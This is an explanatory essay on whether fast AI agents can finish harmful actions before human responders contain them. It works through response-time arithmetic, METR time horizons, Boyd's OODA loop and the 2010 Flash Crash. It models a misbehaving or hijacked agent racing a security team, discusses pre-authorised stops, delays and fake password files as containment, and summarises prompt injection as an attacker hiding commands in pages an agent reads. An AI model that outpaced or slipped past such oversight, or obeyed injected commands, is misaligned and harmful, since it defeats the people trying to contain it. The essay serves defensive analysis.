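# Whether Fast AI Agents Can Outrun Human Responders

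## Decision cycles, response time and task length

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. The model reads the current state of a task, chooses an action (running a command, opening a web page, sending a message), gets the result and chooses again, usually without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and look for security holes. An agent that goes wrong, or that someone has directed to do damage, runs the same loop at the same speed.

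The main question is when an agent's speed lets it finish something harmful before people can work out what is happening and stop it. Counting the agent's actions doesn't help much to answer this. Suppose an agent starts to misbehave inside a company's network an hour before the security team meets, and takes one action every ten seconds. By the time the team meets, the agent has taken 360 actions, which may have completed a theft or may all have been wrong guesses at one password.

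A decision cycle is one round of noticing, interpreting, choosing and acting by a person, organisation or machine. The US Air Force officer John Boyd called it the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide, act. Tempo is the rate at which one side completes decision cycles compared with its opponent. An agent that acts every ten seconds has a large advantage over a team that meets once an hour, but none over a filter that checks every command before it runs.

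Response time runs from an agent's first harmful action to containment, the point at which the agent can do no further damage. It is the total time taken to detect the action, investigate it, decide on a response and contain the agent. Time to harm runs from the same first action to damage that nobody can undo, such as copying customer records to an outside server. Deleting files that the company has backed up doesn't count, because the company can restore them.

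### Four things "fast" can mean

In the plainest sense, a fast agent has a short delay per action, and language models are not especially quick by that measure. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) gives timings for calls to OpenAI's models in a system that finds and scores research papers. Calls took an average of 9 seconds to interpret a request, 19 seconds to write search queries and 25 seconds to score a paper, and the slowest call took 58 seconds. A person can type a familiar command in less time than any of those averages, though the sample is small (72 calls).

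At 25 seconds a call, one agent makes about 140 calls an hour and can keep going day and night, which a person can't. This kind of speed, measured in actions per hour, can increase even if the delay per call stays the same, for instance when the agent packs several commands into one call.

The number of agents working in parallel also matters. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports figures OpenAI published in November 2026. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. Agents did 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher each day, with a workday defined as eight hours of continuous running.

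Finally, "fast" can mean that the whole task is finished early. This meaning decides whether responders come too late. The other three matter only if they make the task finish sooner, which they don't always do. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that leading agent systems take 10 to 60 minutes per task in realistic settings such as operating a computer. Agents can also finish early by taking fewer actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is a large part of why agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, since they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

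### Why more agents do not shorten a chain

Sixteen agents do not make a job sixteen times shorter, because some steps need the result of an earlier one. For example, an intruder must find a password before using it. *LAMaS* (2026), a paper on organising groups of agents, counts every call towards cost but only the calls on the critical path towards time. The critical path is the longest chain of calls that depend on one another.

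The paper-scoring system spends about 28 seconds on its two opening stages and then about 25 seconds on each paper, scoring up to five papers at once. For five papers, *AgentR* estimates a total of 53 seconds in parallel and 155 seconds one after another, excluding queues and rate limits. Five workers make the system only 2.9 times faster because adding workers does not shorten the opening stages.

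The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out for processors. If F is the share of the work that can run side by side and N is the number of workers, the speed-up S is

S = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/N)

If four fifths of a job can be done in parallel, five agents finish it 2.8 times as fast as one agent, and a hundred agents finish it 4.8 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make it five times as fast, because the remaining fifth still takes the same amount of time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adjusts this calculation for the effort that agents lose in coordinating with each other. It replaces F/N, the parallel share of the work divided by the number of agents, with F/(NE), where E is below 1. If E is one half, five agents finish only 1.9 times as fast as one. The paper offers this as an order-of-magnitude guide to where adding agents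 stops being worthwhile.

There is some direct evidence that Amdahl's law carries over from processors to agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models on tasks with fixed dependencies, and assigned the subtasks in advance so that disagreements over who does what would not affect the result. The gains stayed within the limit set by Amdahl's law, and highly serial tasks gained almost nothing from extra agents. Systems in less controlled conditions can do worse. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that existing parallel systems often miss the expected speed-up and are sometimes slower than their sequential counterparts.

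Running agents in parallel can still help an intruder a lot. A hundred agents can each try a different way to complete the same step, which ends when the first one succeeds. They can also attack a hundred companies at once, with each attack proceeding independently. But if step 40 needs the result of step 39, it can't start until step 39 is finished.

### The condition for responders to be in time

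Responders are in time only if

detection + investigation + decision + containment < time to harm

Security specialists used this condition long before AI agents existed. Winn Schwartau, who calls his version Time Based Security, writes it as P > D + R, meaning that a protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. His example is a jewellery-store robbery. The police need 20 seconds to analyse the alarm call, 20 more to call a car, and one to four minutes for the car to arrive. The robbers count on having two minutes and plan to be gone by then. If the window offers no protection (P = 0), the store's only defence is detection and reaction, which together take 121 seconds.

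A US military handbook on physical security, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, makes the same comparison for buildings. The time an intruder needs to break through the barriers and move between them should equal the time the guards need to respond. The handbook counts both times from first detection, so time spent crossing a fence unnoticed is excluded. The condition above counts from the first harmful action and includes detection in the response time. The two conditions agree when detection comes after that action, because the time before detection is then added to both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

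Quick detection doesn't guarantee a quick response. In February 2014, the co-pilot of Ethiopian Airlines flight 702 hijacked the plane, informed ground control and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. Response times measured in drills during working hours are therefore a poor guide to response times at night or on weekends.

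In a hypothetical example, a security team needs ten minutes to detect an attack, two hours to investigate it, thirty minutes to decide what to do and twenty minutes to contain it, for a total of three hours. The attack has 60 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the last step causes the irreversible damage. If each step takes ten minutes, the whole attack would take ten hours, and the team stops it after step 18, with seven hours to spare. If each step takes one minute, the attack finishes in an hour, when the team is only 50 minutes into its investigation. The team can prevent the damage only if each step takes more than three minutes.

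In this case, halving the investigation time would save an hour, while an off switch that worked instantly would save only twenty minutes.

| Change to the response | Response time | Steps completed at 10 minutes a step | Steps completed at 1 minute a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 minutes | 18 | All 60 |
| Instant containment | 160 minutes | 16 | All 60 |
| Investigation halved | 120 minutes | 12 | All 60 |
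| No investigation | 60 minutes | 6 | All 60 |
| No investigation and no separate decision | 30 minutes | 3 | 30 |

Neither improvement is enough against the one-minute attack, which ends at minute sixty. Even if investigation took no time, detection, decision and containment would still take an hour. Only the pre-authorised response in the last row is fast enough. It is a stop or restriction that takes effect automatically under conditions people set beforehand, and it will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

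Defenders can also increase the time to harm, as with the handbook's barriers. A single step that the agent can't speed up can be enough, whereas at one minute a step, they would need more than 180 steps to delay an attack for over three hours. If a bank holds every large transfer for a day, the time to harm for theft by large transfer is at least a day, however fast the agent is.

Real attacks are more complicated than this example. Damage often builds up before the final step, so a team that arrives at step 30 may already have lost something. On the other hand, some steps have to wait for a person to open an email or for a nightly job to run, and a team that locks one account early in its investigation may stop the attack without understanding the rest of it. The example also assumes that the agent is able to carry out sixty dependent steps. The best-known measure of that ability is also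 expressed in hours, which can cause confusion.

### Time horizon: hours of human work

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the working time of skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent then gets six runs at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its standard form is

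p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted to that agent. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which b·log t equals a. An 80% horizon uses the same curve and comes out shorter.

Nothing in that procedure involves the time the model takes by the clock. METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, and it doesn't publish exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in one hour or in six. In the invented attack, suppose a human expert needs ten minutes a step. The attack is then a ten-hour task for the slow agent and for the fast one alike. The horizon helps to show whether either could complete it, and tempo determines whether it does so before the team steps in. (If the defenders keep changing the network, the two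 interact, because a faster agent has fewer changes to cope with.)

Running agents in parallel doesn't lengthen their time horizon. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

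METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier horizons of a few hours.

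The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

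Figures from everyday work are lower. In OpenAI data reported by iXBT, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is closer to a few hours than to a week, though staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may have chosen differently as models improved. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

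For an attack on a defended network, the kind of task probably matters more than the average. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents complete software projects worth days or weeks of expert time where progress is easy to check, but do significantly worse where a task calls for strategic judgement, stealth or a model of what an adversary will do. An intruder facing a live security team needs all three. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations from the November tasks useful, which suggests that judgement is still weak in newer models. The finding on stealth and adversaries comes from an assessment of early 2026, and newer models may do better.

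## Air combat and Boyd's decision loop

The idea that one side can win by acting before its opponent has made sense of the previous move is much older than AI agents. Most people who use it today got it from John Boyd, who flew F-86 Sabres at the end of the Korean War, taught fighter tactics and later worked at the Pentagon. Boyd wrote very little down, but he presented his theory in more than 1,500 briefings, which he kept changing. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) transcribes some of the recorded briefings.

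People have taken two theories from Boyd's briefings. In the first, the faster side wins, so an agent that acts every few seconds should beat any group of people. In the second, the outcome depends on how well each side understands the situation, and speed helps mainly when it damages the other side's understanding. The evidence from air combat is weaker than the popularity of Boyd's ideas suggests, but it fits the second theory better.

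### From Korea to "Patterns of Conflict"

The US Air Force believed that Sabres in Korea had shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost. Boyd found this odd, because the MiG was faster, climbed better and could fly higher. American pilots generally had more training and experience, but he didn't think that could explain so large a gap.

*The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, by the military historian Stephen Robinson, describes how Boyd singled out two features of the Sabre. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which Boyd compared to power steering in a car, let him switch quickly between manoeuvres. A Sabre pilot could therefore notice and respond to changes sooner. After a few exchanges, the MiG pilot would be answering a manoeuvre that the Sabre had already finished.

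Boyd then extended the idea beyond Korea. According to *Fast transients?* (2010), from Slightly East of New, a website about his work, he argued that a fighter needs to be able to gain energy, by flying higher and faster, to lose it, and above all to switch quickly between the two. He called these switches fast transients. On his next slide he applied the idea to conflict in general, arguing that a side that works at a faster tempo than its adversaries will seem ambiguous to them and cause confusion and disorder. That is a large step, since dogfights between single aircraft with short-range weapons don't have much in common with wars between armies.

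Besides Korea, the slides collected in Slightly East of New (2010) list the 1974 competition between the YF-16 and YF-17 prototype fighters, Israel's 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe and Germany's 1940 defeat of France. Boyd gave conflicting accounts of which case the loop came from. In the early 1980s an Army historian sent him a critique that traced it to Korea, and Boyd replied that it came from the prototype flight tests. But Korea was the main example in his 1978 version of "Patterns of Conflict", the briefing that made him famous, and Robinson shows that supporters kept citing the ten-to-one ratio for decades.

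### The four steps and the arrows between them

In the 1978 briefing, Boyd spoke of an "observation-decision-action loop", with no separate step for orientation. The later version has four steps. Suppose a pilot sees an enemy aircraft drop its nose (observe). He takes this as the start of an escape or as bait, depending on what he has seen other pilots do (orient). He chooses to follow or to hold his altitude (decide), and moves the controls (act). The enemy reacts, which gives the pilot something new to observe.

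Armies overlap the steps of Boyd's loop, although drawing it as a circle makes it look like a procedure that people complete one step at a time. A divisional operation takes about 24 hours to carry out and at least 12 to plan, so a division that finished each step before starting the next could not respond in under 36 hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, divisions responded much faster than that because their staffs kept observing and planning while the troops were moving.

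In Boyd's last diagram, from the mid-1990s, observations feed forward into orientation, then decision, then action, while feedback runs from both decision and action to observation. Orientation draws on cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and new information, and on taking old ideas apart and putting new ones together. Two more arrows, which Boyd labelled "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation, one to observation and one to action. The first means that what a person already believes affects what he looks for. The second skips the decision step, as when an experienced pilot sees a familiar threat and turns away from it without weighing alternatives.

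In Boyd's full diagram, a side can be fast by skipping a step, but this is safe only if its orientation is good. A pilot who has learned the wrong response will carry it out just as quickly as the right one.

### What "getting inside" the loop means

A pilot gets inside an opponent's loop by changing the situation between the moment the opponent looks and the moment he acts, so that the opponent always acts on outdated information. For example, if a MiG pilot takes three seconds from looking to moving the controls, a Sabre pilot who changes manoeuvre every two seconds will always have made at least one change in that time. If the Sabre pilot changed manoeuvre only every four seconds, the MiG pilot would be acting on current information about a quarter of the time.

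The ratio that matters in this example is the opponent's delay divided by the time between changes. A Sabre pilot who ran through his own loop ten times a second but kept flying straight would gain nothing, because the MiG pilot's picture would stay up to date. Similarly, if a security team spends two hours investigating an intruder that moves to another machine every ten minutes, the team's findings are twelve moves old by the end. The findings would still be good if the intruder spent those two hours guessing passwords on one machine, however many guesses it made.

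Being slow is also less of a handicap for someone who can predict an opponent's moves. If the MiG pilot has fought enough Sabres to know that a hard left turn usually comes before a dive, he can aim for where the Sabre will be in three seconds, even though his picture of the fight is out of date.

On the tempo reading of Boyd, the side that completes its decision loop faster wins if the two sides are otherwise about equal. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) summarises Boyd in much the same way. The military historian Martin van Creveld compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two his opponent makes.

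On the orientation reading, a side wins by understanding events better than its opponent and revising that understanding as events change. Speed is one way to spoil the opponent's understanding, along with deception, surprise and moves the opponent has never seen. Frans Osinga, a former Dutch F-16 pilot, wrote the standard study of Boyd's thought, *Science, Strategy and War*. In a passage that Robinson quotes, Osinga describes Boyd's view of air combat as a contest in which a pilot needs a repertoire of moves as well as the ability to switch between them quickly and accurately, given what the opponent can do.

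Most specialists on Boyd favour the orientation reading. Grant Hammond, in his foreword to Brown and Osinga, says that many people have misrepresented the loop as a way to win by speeding up, and that Boyd believed in variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative. INFORMS (2010), an operations research association, published a similar complaint about the slogan that the shorter loop always wins. Both sides can quote Boyd's slide, which recommends a faster tempo "or, better yet," getting inside the adversary's loop. This wording implies that the two are related but different.

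The Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945 is one example used to support the orientation reading. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* attributes the Japanese paralysis partly to Soviet tempo and partly to a gap between what Japanese commanders believed and what was happening. But the Japanese troops were also undertrained, short of fuel and ammunition, and equipped with outdated light tanks, so any competent attack might have beaten them. The Korean case has the same difficulty, and historians have numbers for it.

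### The Korean kill ratios

Later research has cut the ten-to-one figure considerably, but historians disagree about how much. Robinson, who had used the figure in his own 2021 book, gathers the main estimates. In 1985, Walter Kross, an Air Force officer, broke the war down by period. Kenneth Werrell put the overall ratio somewhat below ten to one. Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson thought supply records more reliable than pilots' claims, because an air force has to account for missing equipment. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver called the original number propaganda.

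| Estimate | MiG-15s lost per Sabre lost | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| US Far East Air Forces, final report | 10 | None |
| Kross | No overall figure | 4.9 up to December 1952; 20 in the last six months |
| Werrell | 8.2 | 13 in 1953 |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 | 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions; 9.1 against all other MiG-15 units |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 | None |

Both numbers in the kill ratio were unreliable. By 1952 the Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even if nobody had seen the MiG go down, and it didn't record a Sabre as a combat loss if the aircraft got back to base, even if it never flew again. Officially, enemy action caused only 110 of 224 Sabre losses. If it had caused all 224, any ratio based on the 110 would be about twice as high as it should be.

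Dildy and Thompson's estimate is the most useful for testing Boyd's theory because it separates opponents by skill. The Sabres barely came out ahead against the experienced pilots of the Soviet 303rd and 324th divisions, but shot down nine MiGs for every Sabre lost against everyone else. These figures imply that the two divisions inflicted about 42% of Sabre losses while suffering only about a tenth of MiG losses.

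In both comparisons, the American aircraft had the canopy and controls that Boyd singled out, so these can't account for most of the difference between 1.4 and 9.1. The 1.4 also suggests a rough ceiling on how much they helped, because against pilots of similar skill it reflects the combined effect of the canopy, the controls, American gunsights and the Sabre's other advantages. The ceiling is only rough because the MiG's better climb offset some of those advantages, and because the Sabre changed during the war. The later F-86E and F-86F had more responsive controls than the F-86A, and the two elite divisions left Korea in early 1952, so some of the later American success may have come from better aircraft.

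Many MiGs were lost without a contest of decision cycles. At very high speeds the MiG could flip into a spin, and Sabre pilots probably claimed some of these crashes as kills. Between January and August 1952, the two Soviet divisions that replaced the elite ones suffered almost half their losses during take-off or landing, when American pilots waited over the airfields. The two sides also had different goals. The MiG pilots' job was to stop bombers, which they could do while avoiding Sabres. Soviet pilots also had orders not to cross the coast, so damaged American aircraft could escape to sea.

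Boyd saw little of this. He arrived in March 1953, four months before the armistice, and flew 29 missions when a full tour was about 100. By then the Americans had many more Sabres, and the remaining Soviet pilots were avoiding fights because nobody wanted to be the last to die. A year before Boyd arrived, James Jabara, one of the highest-scoring Sabre aces, told the Royal Air Force that the Americans were losing about one jet for every MiG they shot down.

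The breakdown by opponent fits the orientation reading better than the tempo reading. A supporter could say that the difference between novices and veterans proves the orientation reading, since previous experience is part of orientation. But if training, experience and tactics all count as orientation, almost any victory will fit, and the theory no longer predicts much. To be testable, it needs to predict what happens when the faster side understands the situation less well.

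### AlphaDogfight and the flights since

The contest most often cited as evidence of machine speed in air combat is the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other, one on one and with guns only. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in the same simulator.

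The program had several advantages besides quick reactions. The simulator gave it perfect information about the positions of both aircraft, while the pilot had to find his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. It had also trained on huge numbers of simulated fights, far more than he had flown. It took head-on gun shots that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. In Boyd's terms, the program hardly had to observe, and its orientation suited the contest perfectly because the conditions never changed. A trial that isolated speed would have slowed the program to human reaction time, or given both sides the same imperfect view, and then compared the scores.

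Since then, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program has put AI in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. White (2026), of the US Army War College, writes that the X-62A flew against human pilots and showed that machine learning can move an aircraft into position before a human opponent makes an aggressive manoeuvre. DARPA gave no score when it announced the flights in 2024, so we can't tell from them how often the AI would win. White also credits the AI with anticipating the opponent, which makes it more like the MiG pilot who expects the dive than one who simply reacts faster.

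### Speed as the aim of military AI

Armed forces use the loop to explain the purpose of AI, which they say will let them decide faster than the enemy. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, published by a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, thinks this misleads planners. Talk of outpacing an enemy's loop assumes that the enemy thinks as they do and has similar information. The idea also scales poorly from a fighter pilot, who has one loop, to an army, where many people work at different rates and depend on each other. If someone at one level acts quickly on a bad observation, it can mislead everyone above.

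His most far-reaching objection is about timing. A side can run through its loop so fast that its actions lose any relation to what the enemy is doing, when it would do better to wait for the right moment. The career of Erich Hartmann, the German fighter pilot with 352 official kills in the Second World War, supports him. Robinson describes Hartmann's method as see, decide, attack, break. Hartmann attacked only when he expected to surprise the enemy, fired from very close and left at once. If the enemy spotted him first, he took what he called a coffee break and waited for another chance. Wartime kill claims deserve some suspicion, as the Korean ones do, but his method clearly relied on avoiding the rapid exchange of moves in which a shorter loop would help. Most of his advantage came from attacking opponents who hadn't noticed him and so weren't yet responding.

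Hill and Gerras (2026), also of the Army War College, take the opposite view and question the standard assumption that humans and machines together will outperform either alone. In a network of many sensors and unmanned weapons, they write, a short human delay disrupts coordination among the other parts, and each later decision rests on older information than the one before. People under that pressure will find ways to clear the backlog of decisions, such as hurriedly approving whatever the machine recommends. Their evidence is analogies and a few reported cases rather than experiments, but the mechanism is plausible. Boyd wanted to force an enemy to act on outdated information in the same way.

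The value of a human delay depends on what the person can do with the time and the harm the delay could cause. Against an incoming missile, a few extra seconds of thought barely improve the decision and may lose the ship. Fast automated systems already handle such cases, and White lists the US Navy's Aegis and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as examples. In a political crisis, the delay may be the most valuable part of the process. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by RAND, a research institute, in which machine decision speeds led to quicker escalation and the machines had difficulty responding to de-escalatory signals as people might.

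Simpson and colleagues add that the loop is a poor guide to designing a command system. It leaves out planning, the criteria for stopping and the delays in the system itself, so speed looks like the goal. They warn of a "fragility trap", in which a commander hands decisions to an AI that works very well in expected conditions. When something unexpected happens, the AI fails to recognise it but keeps recommending actions at the same rate. They reject the assumption that such systems get better as people do less, and they propose regularly exposing a system to small shocks so it can learn from them. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare* points out that beliefs and social relationships change at their own rate, however fast a command system runs.

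White thinks the loop is already disappearing. In his account, automated sensing first merges observation and orientation into "recognition", as when an F-35 combines its sensor feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Forecasting then replaces recognition. In the last stage, which he calls "predict-act", the system skips the decision step and acts as soon as its confidence in a prediction passes a preset threshold. People then set the conditions for action beforehand instead of deciding each case.

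This looks like the arrow in Boyd's diagram that runs from orientation straight to action, but an experienced pilot can notice that a familiar situation feels wrong and stop. In a comment on White's article, one reader argues that a merged picture of the battlefield only improves observation, and that acting on it directly skips orientation. The reader also points out that a model's confidence score reflects training data and assumptions from months or years earlier. A high score may mean only that the situation resembles the old data.

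White acknowledges much of the danger. He wants commanders to demand near-certainty before automatic action in an unclear crisis, to accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting, and to make restraint the default when the system is unsure. The last proposal resembles a pre-authorised response in a computer network and has the same weakness, because an enemy who learns the conditions can avoid or deliberately trigger them.

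### When the observations are false

If the faster side misunderstands the situation, its speed should still help under the tempo reading of Boyd but should make things worse under the orientation reading. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue for the latter in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025).

The argument starts from how AI agents get their information. To be useful, an agent has to read web pages, documents and the output of other programs, and an adversary may have written any of these. Language models cannot reliably distinguish the text they are meant to read from the instructions they are meant to follow. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a web page, and the agent may carry it out. This technique is known as prompt injection. An enemy could jam a fighter pilot's radar, but physics limited what the enemy could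 fake, and no such limit applies to text.

An adversary who writes an agent's observations is inside its decision loop without being any faster. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that the loop's speed is irrelevant when the adversary controls its inputs and outputs, and that speed can be a vulnerability because it leaves less time to check. They say an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent doesn't check its inputs, a smart and secure one checks everything slowly, and a fast and secure one has deliberately limited abilities.

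Speed is "irrelevant" only when the adversary controls everything the agent sees. Usually the adversary controls one page or file, and an agent much faster than a person could use some of the time it saves to compare that page or file with other sources. An agent that takes one minute over a step that takes a person ten could check for four more minutes and still finish in half the time. Schneier and Raghavan would answer that checking doesn't help if the same model does it, because text that fooled it once can fool it again. One commenter on the essay objects that people are unreliable too, yet hospitals and shops staffed by people work fairly well. That objection is persuasive when the checks are independent of each other, for instance when a separate program that never reads the web page decides whether a payment may go out.

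The same weakness affects an agent that breaks into a network. If defenders have left a fake password file on a server, the agent may use it within seconds, and the attempted login can automatically trigger an alarm or lock the machine. The defenders don't need to react quickly because they planted the file in advance. However, a more capable agent may recognize the file as fake and not use it.

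## The 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital failure

Defenders who plant a fake password file choose their response before the attack begins. Stock and futures exchanges do the same when they program their computers to halt trading under set conditions. Two accidents in American markets show how much such preset halts can matter. On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

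In both cases, programs traded far faster than people could follow. The 2010 fall in the futures market ended with an automatic five-second pause, before anyone knew the cause. Knight had no automatic stop on its faulty program. Senior staff saw something odd as soon as the market opened, but the firm looked for the fault while the program kept trading, and one attempted repair made the problem worse.

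### How the Flash Crash happened

The crash began in the market for E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000, and all traded on one electronic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall in share prices, because a gain on the contracts would offset the loss on the shares.

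At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to make up 9% of trading volume, measured over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators.

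Tying sales to volume is usually a precaution, since a busy market can absorb more selling. But volume is a poor measure of demand. If two firms pass one contract back and forth a hundred times, they add a hundred trades to the volume without adding a buyer, and the selling program responds by selling nine more contracts.

Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, and those trades lead the program to sell another 0.09k contracts. If k is above about 11, the selling feeds itself because each round is larger than the one before. Below that, the rounds shrink and the effect dies out.

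The first to buy from the program included high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and keep little of what they buy for long. When longer-term buyers didn't appear, these firms began selling what they had bought, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the CFTC and SEC. Under the 9% rule, the selling program had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that volume alone. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

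At that moment the CME's computers paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall.

### What the fast traders did and did not cause

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), tested whether high-frequency firms were to blame for the whole crash, using records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and labelled 16 of them High Frequency Traders. These 16 accounts made up about a third of trading volume before the crash.

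The researchers compared second-by-second changes in the fast traders' holdings with changes in price. They measured the usual relationship on the three earlier days and then checked whether it differed during the crash. It didn't change significantly while prices were falling. The behavior of a larger group of slower intermediaries, about 190 accounts on a typical day, did change.

The fast traders also lacked the capacity to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Together they never held more than about 4,000, and the slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Another group of traders bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably buying cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares. This helped spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market.

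The fast traders may still have done harm, even if their programs followed the same rules as on any other day, because rules that do little damage in a calm market can do more when buyers are scarce. Kirilenko and colleagues found that shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices dropped much further. The researchers don't claim from their regressions that one caused the other, because prices and holdings affect each other within the same second.

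Albert Kyle, one of the co-authors, was more direct in his slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, where he argued that the fast traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. They softened the fall by buying in the first minutes, then made it worse by selling later. He added that their rapid trading with each other sped up the 75,000-contract sale because of the 9% rule.

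The big seller's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the selling program only posted offers and waited for someone to accept them, which would make it less likely to have caused the crash. But the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which take the best price available. The safest reading is that a very large sale came when traders were nervous and buyers were few, and that the fast traders' reactions sped up the last part of the fall.

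### Why five seconds could be enough

The CME called its pause Stop Logic, after stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level or to buy if it rises to one. In a falling market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, starting a chain. Before letting such a chain run, the CME's system calculated how far it would move the price, and paused trading if the move would exceed six index points, roughly half a percent.

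During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but nobody could buy or sell. The market then reopened with an auction like the one at the start of each day, in which the exchange uses the waiting orders to set a single starting price.

The five-second pause broke the chain of stop orders and kept the fast firms from passing contracts around. It also gave buyers time to return and let their orders build up. In a fast market with few buyers, sellers use up each new buy order almost as soon as it arrives, so the price keeps falling even if more orders are on the way. Five seconds is a very long time for a trading program but barely enough for a person to notice that trading has stopped, so the buyers who came back in time were probably programs, or people who already had an order ready.

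The five-second pause was enough to stop the fall because it changed how the market reacted to the sale, even though the selling continued afterward. The selling program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the rest as the market recovered. The pause also could not have slowed the program much by cutting volume, because the program measured volume over a minute, and five seconds is only a twelfth of that.

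A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Prices had already fallen a long way, and bargain hunters might have arrived a few seconds later anyway. Still, the E-mini had been falling for 13 minutes and stopped falling as soon as the pause ended, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The stock market had no equivalent pause for individual shares, and many of them kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary customers whose stop orders were triggered when hardly anyone was buying. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which reversed much of the harm. Because they could do this after the market closed, they had far longer than a few minutes to act under the response-time condition described earlier.

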